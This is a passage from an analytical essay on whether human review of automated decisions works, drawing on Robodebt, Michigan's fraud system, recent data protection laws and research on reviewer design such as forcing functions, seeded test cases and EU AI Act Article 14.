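Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the scheme in 2017 and supplied some evidence against the first premise. In about 20 per cent of cases, contact with the recipient led to no debt, a rate consistent with the earlier manual process. If officers and software cleared people at the same rate, the officers may have added little.

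The inference is weak because the two processes handled different kinds of cases. Officers had examined the files most likely to contain an overpayment, while the department planned to apply the new scheme to 866,857 possible overpayments from only three financial years. A larger and less carefully chosen group should contain a higher share of people who owe nothing. If the share cleared stayed at 20 per cent, the online process was probably clearing a smaller share of the people who owed nothing. The figure also leaves out people who owed something but received a demand for too much.

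The Ombudsman concluded in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law, and the department resumed it after a pause. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, found that parts of the averaging were unlawful. In May 2020, according to a later Commonwealth Ombudsman report, the government announced that it would refund repayments based wholly or partly on averaging.

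The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) partly explains the Ombudsman's mistake. The Commission found that one senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, and that another had intentionally misled Department of Social Services officers in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. Lawyers at the department had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, but the proposal Cabinet approved never mentioned averaging and stated that the scheme needed no new legislation. The Commission cleared the other four people it investigated and found too little admissible evidence to refer anyone for prosecution.

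Two forms of scrutiny above the level of the individual case had therefore failed in Robodebt. The case shows that overseers depend on what officials tell them, while an officer who asks a recipient for her payslips gets information that the officer's superiors do not control. This does not refute Green's proposal for institutional oversight, which calls for public justification, because the Cabinet submission was confidential.

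### Why organisations remove reviewers

The second premise is a prediction about what agencies and firms do when the law does not require review. Crootof and colleagues identify several pressures to remove humans, of which cost is the simplest. Trading algorithms buy and sell shares in millionths of a second, so a firm that made a person approve each trade would lose to its competitors. YouTube received more than 500 hours of video every minute in early 2020. Automated systems flagged about 5.7 million of the roughly 6.1 million videos it removed in the first three months of that year. A legislature could require human approval in either field, but if it doesn't, firms will decide based on cost.

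Robodebt is good evidence that the same pressure operates in government. Ministers expected a package of measures to save 1.7 billion Australian dollars over five years, mostly through Robodebt's income matching. The department had promised to eliminate the cost of reviewers, and the Royal Commission described the plan to handle most cases online, with little or no staff involvement, as critical to the savings.

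Company law adds to this pressure. Executives have a fiduciary duty to manage the company's assets in the shareholders' interest. Crootof and colleagues acknowledge that courts seldom second-guess executives' decisions on such matters, so a firm would be unlikely to lose a lawsuit for keeping its reviewers. They think the duty matters more as a norm, because it encourages executives to put measurable performance ahead of dignity or fairness and gives them a respectable reason for cutting staff.

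Liability can remove a reviewer's independence while leaving her in her job. Crootof and colleagues cite Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau's argument that once diagnostic software outperforms doctors, courts may treat following it as the standard of care in malpractice cases. A doctor who departed from the software and harmed a patient would then be liable, so she would have good reason to agree with it every time. Her skills would fade, and her review would become less meaningful each year.

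Organisations also engage in regulatory arbitrage, arranging their work so that a burdensome rule does not apply. They may leave people out of a process, for example, because human involvement would bring legal duties. The US National Security Agency reportedly kept people away from much of the material it collected, on the theory that a computer's examination of it was not a "search" under the Constitution. YouTube reportedly automates copyright removals partly because a human reviewer would be expected to consider fair use, which is slow and expensive.

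But even when the law doesn't require human review, it often gives organizations reasons to keep it. In the United States, software that helps clinicians make diagnoses can avoid regulation as a medical device if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Duke University worked with regulators to make sure that Sepsis Watch, its system for warning of a dangerous reaction to infection, qualified for this exemption. Government agencies may keep a human involved because American courts have struck down some algorithmic decisions for denying people due process. In Houston, teachers successfully challenged a secret scoring system that affected their jobs. A firm may also want an employee involved who can be blamed if something goes wrong.

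The second premise is therefore too simple, because some organisations will keep reviewers for their own protection even if mandates end. But Crootof and colleagues point out that this incentive does not require the reviewer to be effective. A hospital that wants someone else to carry the liability needs a doctor to sign off, even if she never disagrees. If a legislature repeals a mandate without replacing it, organisations are most likely to keep the reviewers who protect them and cut those who spend an hour on the telephone finding out what a claimant earned.

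This prediction is more worrying than the one defenders usually make, and it should worry critics too, since a repeal could leave the moral crumple zone in place while ending the useful work that reviewers do. It is based only on incentives and selected examples. A direct test would compare similar organisations before and after a legislature dropped a working mandate, but recent legal changes do not yet make that possible.

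### Lobel's case for keeping humans out

The law professor Orly Lobel would go further than repealing review requirements. In a 2022 draft of *The Law of AI for Good*, which Crootof and colleagues quote, she argues that the law should prohibit people from entering the loop where their involvement would reduce the benefits of automation and risk error and bias.

The reasoning behind such a ban can be set out in steps.

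1. For some tasks, software makes fewer or less biased errors than people do.
2. A person who can override it will sometimes do so wrongly.
3. If her wrong overrides outnumber her right ones, every use of the power makes the results worse on balance.
4. People tend to use the power when they have it, so making review optional will not prevent the harm.
5. The law should therefore withhold the power.

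Angelova and colleagues' results for bail judges support the second and third steps, and a defendant wrongly jailed by a judge who overrode the algorithm might reasonably ask why the law let the judge interfere. Defenders usually reply that some review is better than none, but this assumes that these steps are false.

The first step is much harder to establish in practice. Michigan's agency would have claimed in 2013 that its software was more reliable than its overstretched staff. If a statute had then barred staff from changing the results, an official could have heard Martin explain that she was paid fortnightly but could not have corrected the result. A ban is safe only where someone independent has measured the software's errors and keeps measuring them, because software that was accurate last year can fail after the data change. The ban would also block the one kind of override that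 everyone accepts, which is for a decisive fact the software doesn't consider, like the broken leg in Meehl's example.

A narrower ban would avoid some of these problems. It could stop an official from changing a result before it takes effect but still let the person affected appeal. In bail cases, it could forbid judges from jailing someone a tested program would release but let them release someone the program would jail. The bail version would also suit anyone who thinks wrongful detention is a worse error than wrongful release. Neither version follows from Lobel's sentence alone, but each is easier to defend than a rule against all human involvement.

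When they wrote, Crootof and colleagues knew of no law that prohibited a human in the loop, but they mention older rules that limited discretion for similar reasons. Mandatory sentencing laws were meant to make judges consistent, but later court decisions gave back much of the judges' discretion. Workers' compensation tables assign a fixed sum to each kind of injury, and nobody can adjust it. The tables suggest that people will accept a rigid rule when it is public and simple enough for an injured worker to look up, neither of which is true of a secret risk model.

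### Legal changes in both directions

Article 20 of Brazil's general data protection law, passed in 2018, originally let people ask for a "natural person" to review a decision made solely by automated means. A presidential decree removed those words in December 2018. In 2019 Congress tried to restore a limited right to human review, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it, arguing that human review would make many start-ups' business models unworkable and reduce the supply of credit. People can still ask for a review, but the article no longer requires a human to carry it out.

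This case cannot test the second premise, because no Brazilian bank ever operated under the original requirement and there is no earlier period to compare with. The data protection law did not take effect until September 2020, after the requirement for a human reviewer had been removed from the text. In his veto, the president defended the removal on grounds of cost, without claiming that software reviews decisions better. Not all legislators accepted his argument. An AI bill that the Brazilian Senate passed in December 2024 included a right to human review for people affected by high-risk systems.

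Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows software alone to make significant decisions much more widely than the old rule, Article 22 of the GDPR, with human review available afterwards. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive information such as health data. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated unless a human had "meaningful" involvement, so an employer cannot avoid these duties by having somebody sign a list of decisions.

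In Baum and Laux's terms, the Act turns some gates into switches. A lender that once needed an officer to approve each refusal may now refuse automatically and wait for complaints. Few applicants may complain if they object as rarely as Medicare Advantage patients do. The Act could therefore greatly reduce the number of decisions that a human sees, even though it leaves the legal right to human review almost intact.

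In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a smaller step in the same direction as part of its Digital Omnibus package. This proposal is separate from the law that postponed parts of the AI Act. Lawyers disagree about whether automation can be "necessary" under the GDPR's contract exception when a person could do the job. The proposal would establish that it can, while keeping the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision.

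Each of these three changes keeps some way to challenge a result, and Britain and the European Commission also keep a human involved. This counts against the claim that governments which weaken review leave people with nothing. The changes suggest that legislators tend to remove checks that happen by default and keep those that people have to request. None of the three requires an agency to justify its algorithm publicly in exchange, which is the replacement Green wants.

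Michigan moved in the opposite direction by requiring human review. The Michigan Legislature's *Enrolled House Bill No. 4982* (2016), in force since April 2017, forbids the agency to find fraud "solely" because a computer has identified a discrepancy. An employee or agent must examine the facts and independently determine that the claimant or employer is responsible for a willful or intentional violation. This is more exact than most review mandates because it gives the reviewer a specific question that comparing wage records cannot settle.

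The same statute also barred the agency from reducing someone's benefit based on averaged quarterly wages, the rule that had misled the investigators. For benefit years starting from May 2017, the agency cannot establish fraud over unreported earnings unless it has weekly wage figures from the employer. In settling a federal lawsuit, the agency also agreed to make all reasonable attempts to contact claimants, send fraud findings by post as well as email, and delay collection during an appeal, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

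The mandate's own effect is very difficult to measure. WGVU News' *Michigan bars adjudicating fraud cases without human OK* (2017) reports that the agency had already returned fraud decisions to its staff in August 2015, and that the law made this practice a legal requirement. Even if false accusations fell sharply afterwards, the drop might be due to the weekly wage figures. The reasons for the earlier reversals suggest that much of it would be.

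California passed a law in September 2026 against firing workers by AI alone. Less than a year earlier, in October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a bill on automated decisions at work. The law is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect. As with older bans on solely automated decisions, its value will depend on what a manager has to do before the decision counts as hers. If she can approve fifty dismissals in an afternoon without speaking to any of the workers, little will have changed except that a manager now signs the dismissal letters.

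### Whether the choice is a false one

Critics reply that the removal argument only compares using a flawed algorithm with human review to using it without review, and leaves out the option of not using it at all. They argue that if software accuses innocent people so often that only human review makes it tolerable, the agency should stop using it.

Both scandals lend considerable support to the answer that the policies themselves were at fault. Michigan could have stopped averaging wages instead of relying on investigators to protect people from the results. In Australia the central calculation was unlawful, and having compliance officers review it would not have made it lawful. A defender who cites either case only to show that humans should have checked the results risks mistaking a bad policy for a shortage of reviewers.

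The Australian case does not fully fit the critics' answer, however. Before Robodebt, software compared the records and selected files, and an officer then investigated each one before anyone owed anything. That was individual human review of a machine's output, and most of the Royal Commission's criticisms concern its removal. The software's matches were poor proof of a debt but a reasonable guide to where an officer should look. An algorithm that should not decide cases on its own can still be useful for finding cases to investigate, so its need for human review is not always a reason to abandon it.

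Critics can accept this and still insist that someone establish that the conditions for effective review hold before an agency relies on its reviewers. The old process worked, as far as anyone knows, because the officer obtained evidence that the software lacked and the department did not treat the mismatch as proof. Green's institutional oversight would require something close to this check, and the removal argument gives no reason to reject it.

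The remaining dispute is about what happens before a replacement for individual review is in place. Australia's experience gives some support to the defenders' fear that one will never arrive, even though the government responded seriously to the Robodebt scandal. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, with a clear path to review, published business rules and algorithms, and a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted these recommendations, at least in principle.

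Automated decisions were still causing trouble more than a year after the Robodebt Royal Commission reported. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* describes automated cancellations of job seekers' income support, some of which officials did not pause until September 2024, and others that may have been unlawful. Terry Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes of harm. Change came this slowly even after a national scandal and a public inquiry, so a quiet repeal of review requirements is unlikely to bring it about any faster.

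Critics think that a token reviewer delays stronger safeguards, and they can draw a different lesson from the same history. In Michigan and Australia, software decided most of the disputed cases without a reviewer, the harm became visible, and reform followed. Michigan's ban on wage averaging might have taken longer if investigators had signed every finding. But reform that comes this way comes only after serious harm. Michigan reversed nearly 44,000 findings, dropped criminal charges against 186 people, as the Associated Press' *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* reports, and in 2024 settled with about 3,000 claimants for $20 million. Some claimants had lost their homes before the state admitted its mistake. It would have been better to discover the faulty rule through an officer's telephone call, if a call could have revealed it.

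A legislature could avoid much of the dispute by keeping the mandate in force for each system until the agency had published its evidence and won approval to run that system with less review or none. This would address defenders' worry that a replacement for review might never come and critics' objection to accepting a human signature as permanent proof of safety. The agency would have a strong incentive to produce the evidence, since it would have to pay for more reviews with each month of delay. The arrangement would still fail if the agency could meet the mandate cheaply with rubber-stamp reviews, because it would then have no reason to seek approval.

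## Whether better reviewer design answers the critique

An agency that can satisfy a review mandate with five-second checks has little reason to pay for better reviews. Many defenders of human review therefore blame the way agencies organise the job, not the reviewer. They argue that a reviewer with enough time, evidence and authority would catch the errors she now misses.

Any change to the reviewer's job has to make her better at telling the machine's errors from its correct outputs, not just more suspicious, because suspicion raises both her catch rate and her false-override rate. If the machine errs 10 per cent of the time, a rise of one percentage point in the false-override rate cancels out a rise of nine points in the catch rate.

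### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

A reviewer who sees the software's answer first tends to reason from it. An agency can prevent this by making her record her own judgement before the software shows its answer. She can then recheck the cases where the two differ, so in theory she catches more errors without distrusting the software's other answers.

This is a cognitive forcing function, a step built into a task to interrupt quick, habitual thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the method to medicine and aviation, where it takes forms such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". It also warns that too much disruption can overload people and make them perform worse.

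In the best-known test with AI advice, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. One group had no help, and two groups saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. The other three groups each faced a different forcing function. One group decided before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer, another waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third had to click a button to see it.

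People followed wrong suggestions less often with the forcing functions than when the suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. But they still accepted some wrong suggestions when they would have decided better without the AI. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. The benefit was also greater for people high in "need for cognition", meaning those more motivated to make a mental effort.

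Dislike of the design matters in an office, where staff have to use it every day. An officer with 80 files to clear could type anything in the first box to unlock the machine's answer. The finding on wrong suggestions covers only how often people caught them, and an agency would also need to know whether the same people rejected more of the right suggestions.

Later evidence is less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026), summarizing earlier research, reports that three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 participants assessed the risk of psychiatric patients becoming violent. The failure was clearest among participants low in need for cognition. This task is much more like a bail decision than choosing ingredients is. Green and Chen's participants also made their best forecasts when they made their own prediction first, but they still could not tell when the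 score was performing badly.

A plausible reason for the difference is that a reviewer can look at the meal again and see which ingredient the AI got wrong, but has nothing new to look at when reconsidering a patient's future.

### Explanations

Software can also show the reviewer why it reached a result. If it lists wages from a firm where the claimant never worked, the reviewer can reject the result, and if the listed facts are right, she can let it stand. Used this way, explanations would raise the catch rate without adding false overrides.

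Explanations have often made people trust a wrong recommendation more. Green cites research in which even explanations with no basis in how the algorithm worked had this effect. In another study he cites, transparency about a model made people worse at detecting and correcting its errors. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people form a general impression of the AI's competence, rarely working through each explanation, and that the mere presence of an explanation can improve that impression.

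Explanations do help in some tasks. *AI Watchdog* also summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking an answer took less effort than working it out. An officer can quickly compare two payslips that the software has marked as inconsistent. But if the software lists a dozen factors behind a 60 per cent risk of reoffending, she has to make the forecast herself to know whether it weighed them properly.

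Designers can sometimes make checking easier. In one experiment, people became better at verifying an AI's data analysis when the software divided the work into steps and assumptions they could edit. A benefits calculation could be laid out similarly, with each week's earnings on a separate line. But a forecast of somebody's behaviour has no such steps, so a reviewer can check only the facts that went into it.

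### Records, time and caseload

Access to the underlying records gives a reviewer evidence that doesn't come from the machine. The workers in Allegheny County had this access, which probably helped them depart from wrong scores. In *Rethinking the Loop*, a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) recommend that staff see the raw data wherever possible, not just the system's interpretation of them. They also recommend that agencies present the AI's output alongside other information, so that staff don't give it too much weight.

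Good records should help a reviewer reject wrong outputs and confirm right ones, but records help much less when they contain the same error as the output. Michigan's investigators could not tell from a claimant's quarterly wages what she had earned each week. An agency that wants reviewers to catch such mistakes has to let them seek new evidence by calling the employer or the claimant.

Reading and calling take time, which can run out quickly. In an experiment reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in computer science and psychology to check an AI's grading of two student exercises, each with 41 answers. The experts had 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

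Participants felt better about narrower strategies. Some used what they knew of the AI's weaknesses to look for points it had awarded wrongly. Others concentrated on borderline cases or on answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade. Each strategy can miss errors. A reviewer who looks only for undeserved points will not correct marks that are too low, and the enjoyable answers may not be the ones with errors. The workshops were meant to generate ideas for software design and did not measure whether any strategy caught more mistakes.

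An agency can reduce the pressure by hiring more reviewers as the number of automated decisions grows. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban add that an agency that cannot review cases promptly should consider presuming in the applicant's favour. The agency would then bear the cost of its own understaffing, although the applicant could suffer if the agency later demanded the money back.

More time also helps only if managers let staff use it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting outputs quickly. They also note that people are bad at staying alert through long periods of passive monitoring, so a reviewer given twice as long to watch a screen may not notice twice as much.

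### Authority, training and feedback

A reviewer who notices an error may still approve it if an override requires a form, a supervisor's signature and an awkward conversation, while agreement requires one click. Removing these burdens should raise her catch rate, but it also makes bad overrides easier. Most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied had ample authority and used it badly. An agency could instead make the effort more equal by asking reviewers to give reasons for a random sample of their agreements as well as for their overrides.

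The agency must also be clear about what an override can do. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban give the example of software that sets a patient's level of home care. Staff need to know whether they can replace the result entirely or only adjust it by a certain margin. Even officials who formally have full authority might not use it. The same report says that hearing officers in benefits cases often defer to the software or lack other criteria for reaching a different result.

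Authority affects how people see their own part in a failure. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. This is a reason not to hold powerless reviewers responsible, but it does not show that people with more choice would prevent more crashes.

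Training should work by teaching reviewers what the machine's errors look like, and general warnings are a poor substitute. When the European Commission's Joint Research Centre warned participants about a discriminatory model, they still followed it as often as a fair one. Clinical studies that Buçinca and colleagues cite found that forcing functions improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about common mistakes in advance.

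Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban admit that nobody yet knows what training for these reviewers should contain. Their advice to tell staff about known bugs and common failures is sensible in the weeks before a repair. But they would have senior staff correct software that regularly underestimates the care people with cerebral palsy need, rather than expect reviewers to adjust each case.

Feedback on outcomes could teach a reviewer which of her overrides were right. A benefits officer could learn this from appeals, if the agency sent her the results. But in Green and Chen's experiment, participants who saw the true outcome after each case were the only ones given help who did no better than those without advice. A single outcome is weak evidence about a forecast, since one in five defendants with a 20 per cent risk of reoffending will reoffend even if the forecasts are perfect.

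Feedback can also mislead bail judges, because they see outcomes only for the people they release. A judge who learns from those outcomes alone is likely to become harsher, which will raise her false-override rate on release recommendations.

### Testing reviewers with known errors

Airports face a similar problem with the screeners who watch X-ray images of bags. Real weapons are so rare that a screener may go for months without seeing one, so her employer cannot judge her vigilance from ordinary bags. Many airports therefore use software that occasionally inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The software records whether she reports the weapon or misses it, and in either case notifies her of the test and her result.

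An agency can do the same with seeded test cases, which are files with known answers that it slips into a reviewer's queue. Most agencies have no measure of the catch rate that doesn't depend on the reviewers' own opinions, and seeded cases provide one. They may also keep reviewers alert, since people tend to miss things more often when what they're searching for is very rare. Seeded cases also provide feedback within minutes.

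The agency has to seed right outputs as well as wrong ones, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. Suppose it gives an officer 50 wrong outputs and 200 right ones over a year. She corrects 20 of the wrong ones and wrongly overrides 6 of the right ones, so her measured catch rate is 40 per cent and her false-override rate is 3 per cent. With so few cases, the usual margins of error put her catch rate between about 28 and 54 per cent and her false-override rate between about 1 and 6 per cent.

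If the machine errs 10 per cent of the time, the reviewer lowers the error rate only if her catch rate is more than nine times her false-override rate. The agency therefore could not be sure from these 250 cases whether she helps. Reviewing them would also take her about 42 hours, at ten minutes a file. The agency would learn more by pooling the results of many reviewers, which would show whether the arrangement works on average, though not whether a particular reviewer should keep the job.

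The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. If most of them are crude, such as a claimant born in 1890, reviewers will score well and still miss subtle errors. And an agency can't plant an error that it doesn't recognise as one. Michigan's unemployment agency would have marked an averaged wage as correct, and an investigator who rejected it would have failed the test.

Seeded cases suit desk work much better than contact with the public. An agency can invent a file, but if the reviewer's job is to telephone the claimant, the agency needs someone to answer the call. It must also ensure that a test result never reaches a real person's account.

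### Why an override quota is a poor test

Regulators have sometimes used an easier measure of whether review is real, which is how often reviewers agree with the algorithm. Green notes that European and British guidance warns organisations that the law may treat decisions as solely automated if reviewers agree too often. This is a reasonable worry, because a reviewer who never disagrees may not be reading the files. But the warning encourages organisations to set a minimum number of overrides, and meeting that minimum is almost no evidence that the overrides are right.

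Suppose a machine makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs, and two reviewers each override 100 of the outputs. The first corrects 70 errors but makes 30 correct outputs wrong, which leaves 60 errors. The second chooses her overrides at random, so she corrects 10 errors and makes 90 correct outputs wrong, which leaves 180. Both reviewers meet the same override quota, even though the second nearly doubles the number of errors.

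An override quota can make even a perfect reviewer harmful. If the software errs 2 per cent of the time, she would override 20 outputs in 1,000. If the agency demanded 50 overrides, she would have to override 30 correct outputs as well, and the agency would end up with 30 errors instead of the 20 it would have had without review.

Override rates are still useful as a warning sign. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend that senior staff investigate if the rate suddenly drops. The software may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped reading. To find out which, the agency can re-examine a sample of both the overrides and the agreements, since the agreements contain the errors that reviewers missed.

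### What an effective reviewer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give a more general account of what these measures should achieve. They treat reducing risk as the purpose of oversight, and argue that a person overseeing a system is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. The right-hand column of the table applies each condition to a benefits office.

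| Condition | What the reviewer must have | How a benefits officer might lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A real ability to change the system or its effects | Her overrides go to a manager who ignores them |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to recognise a risk and know how to reduce it | She sees the score but not the wage records |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out | By the sixtieth file she can no longer concentrate |
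| Fitting intentions | The wish to do what the role requires | She wants to clear the queue because her bonus depends on it |

Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions in the table are together sufficient for moral responsibility. An effective reviewer is therefore morally responsible for the result and also has the right intentions. This connects better reviewer design to the complaint about moral crumple zones, because an agency that says its review works has to give the reviewer enough power and knowledge for blame to be fair.

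The account is more useful for diagnosing failure than for predicting success. An officer who misses an error because she misreads a payslip lacked the knowledge she needed in that case, even if her training and records looked adequate beforehand. An agency still has to test what its reviewers do, because it cannot infer a catch rate from checking that its office meets the four conditions.

*Rethinking the Loop* and *Keeping an Eye on AI* both try to turn such conditions into practical advice, and both conclude that a lone reviewer needs support from people who can change the system. Gaube and colleagues divide this work into three layers. Somebody corrects individual outputs as they appear, somebody else looks for patterns and redesigns the system, and compliance staff enforce the law and contracts. For example, a radiologist might correct one scan report and tell a safety officer that the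 software keeps missing the same kind of bleed.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban differ most from Gaube and colleagues over who should take part. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want benefit recipients and their advocates involved from the decision to consider AI through to its daily use. They want these participants to be paid for their time and to have formal powers, at least to obtain information. Recipients can tell when a record isn't theirs, but staff may not be able to. Gaube and colleagues focus on the organisation running the system and provide a template for it to record what each overseer should look for, when she should act and what authority she has.

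Neither publication shows that its advice reduces errors. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban drew on a workshop and existing research, and they acknowledge that this research does not settle which techniques suit benefits work. Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that two overseers might each leave a problem for the other to handle. Finding this on paper is useful, but it does not show that people using the template would catch more mistakes.

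### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act puts some of these conditions into law. Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

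The Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anybody acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities from this requirement as disproportionate. Separate verification could prevent a repeat of what happened in London, where officers on the street never rejected a match that the control room had accepted.

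The amending law of July 2026 postponed Article 14 and other duties for high-risk AI. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring and welfare eligibility, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

Of the four conditions, the Act deals best with power and knowledge. It barely addresses whether an overseer can concentrate or has reason to care, and it sets no maximum caseload. Requiring awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since people who know about the bias still show it. Most importantly, Article 14 specifies no catch rate and no test of whether oversight is effective, so a company could meet every listed requirement on paper while its reviewers miss most of the errors. Gaube and colleagues expect the lack of these measures to make compliance hard to assess.

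### The cost of proper review

Suppose staff need 30 minutes to decide a case without software, or 500 hours for 1,000 cases. If a reviewer spends five minutes checking each automated result, the work takes about 83 hours. But if she must read the file and record her own judgement before she sees the result, she is deciding the case without the software, so the work takes 500 hours again, plus the time to settle disagreements. The organisation must also pay for the software.

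The agency may still get better decisions for its money, but it won't get the savings that were often the reason for automating. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban warn that the resources needed for oversight will probably offset the efficiency agencies hope for. An agency that learns this before buying the software can decide whether better decisions alone justify the price, but if it learns this afterwards, it is likely to cut the reviews.

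Selective review takes less reviewer time. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which software produces a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with at least a chosen probability. The decision takes effect automatically if the set has one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. In some tasks, restricting people to the set made the final decisions more accurate. If a fifth of the 1,000 cases went to a person for 30 minutes each, the reviews would take 100 hours.

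The saving comes from cases that nobody reads. With a 95 per cent guarantee, the right answer may be missing from about 50 of the 1,000 sets, and if such a set has only one answer, the mistake takes effect without anyone seeing it. A person choosing from a longer set cannot correct the mistake unless she is allowed to choose an answer outside it. The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the ones that developers used to calibrate the software, so it offers little protection against a broken leg that the software cannot detect.

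A cheap review works best when a few facts settle the matter. In Martin's case in Michigan, one telephone call could have explained the mismatch without an officer deciding the whole claim again. Such a review can save money and catch errors, provided the agency knows which facts to ask about.

### Green's doubts about improved review

Green accepts that research could improve human review and mentions forcing functions as a promising direction. But he gives three reasons to doubt that design can remove the flaws entirely.

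Green draws on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 about the "ironies of automation", such as asking operators to monitor a machine that outperforms them. Green thinks monitoring is harder than the operators' original task, because judging a prediction is harder than making one. The operators also lose practice. Gaube and colleagues see the same dilemma in AI, which can erode the expertise people need to oversee it.

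Better design can resolve much of this doubt when checking a decision is easier than making it. An officer doesn't have to be better than the software at processing claims to notice that it has confused two people with the same name. Recording her own judgement before seeing the software's would also keep her in practice, but it would use up the time the software saves. But nobody can quickly check a forecast that a defendant will reoffend. The reviewer can verify his record, but after that she has only her own forecast, which is probably worse than the machine's. The failure of forcing functions in the psychiatric experiment is what one would expect from Bainbridge's irony.

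Another doubt is that the mandates rarely specify whether rules or discretion should prevail when they conflict, so nobody can say whether an override is a success. Better screens and longer training cannot settle which should prevail, because that is a political question.

Careful design can at least make the agency notice the question. Before it seeds a test case about a 19-year-old with a high risk score, somebody has to decide whether a judge who shows leniency has made an error. The template from Gaube and colleagues likewise requires an organisation to write down the goals of oversight. Once a legislature has decided that youth should count in the defendant's favour, designers can build a process that implements the decision, and testers can measure how often reviewers follow it.

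Green still worries that good review would lend respectability to systems that are unjust even when they are accurate. If officers rejected every false match from a city's face recognition cameras, the police could say that the cameras never led to a wrongful arrest. The police would still be tracking residents in the street, and residents who object to that would have lost a useful argument against the cameras.

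No improvement to the reviewer's job can answer this objection, because it applies even if she makes no mistakes. A defender can reply that the objection applies equally to every safeguard that works. More accurate software, audits and appeals would all make an unjust system look more respectable, and few people would oppose accurate software for that reason. Green's proposal carries the same risk, since a city council's approval would probably give the cameras more authority than any reviewer could.

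Green's answer is to have policymakers first ask whether a use crosses a "red line", such as a violation of basic rights, and only then consider how accurate the algorithm is or how well people can review it. Evidence of good review then cannot excuse a system that the public should have rejected on principle. For uses that pass, he would have developers test how well people work with the algorithm, first with laypeople and then with the practitioners who will use it, and keep monitoring it once it is in service. Defenders of better-designed review can accept this procedure, since the tests would show whether their designs work, but they would have to give up the claim that a well-equipped reviewer is enough to justify the cameras.
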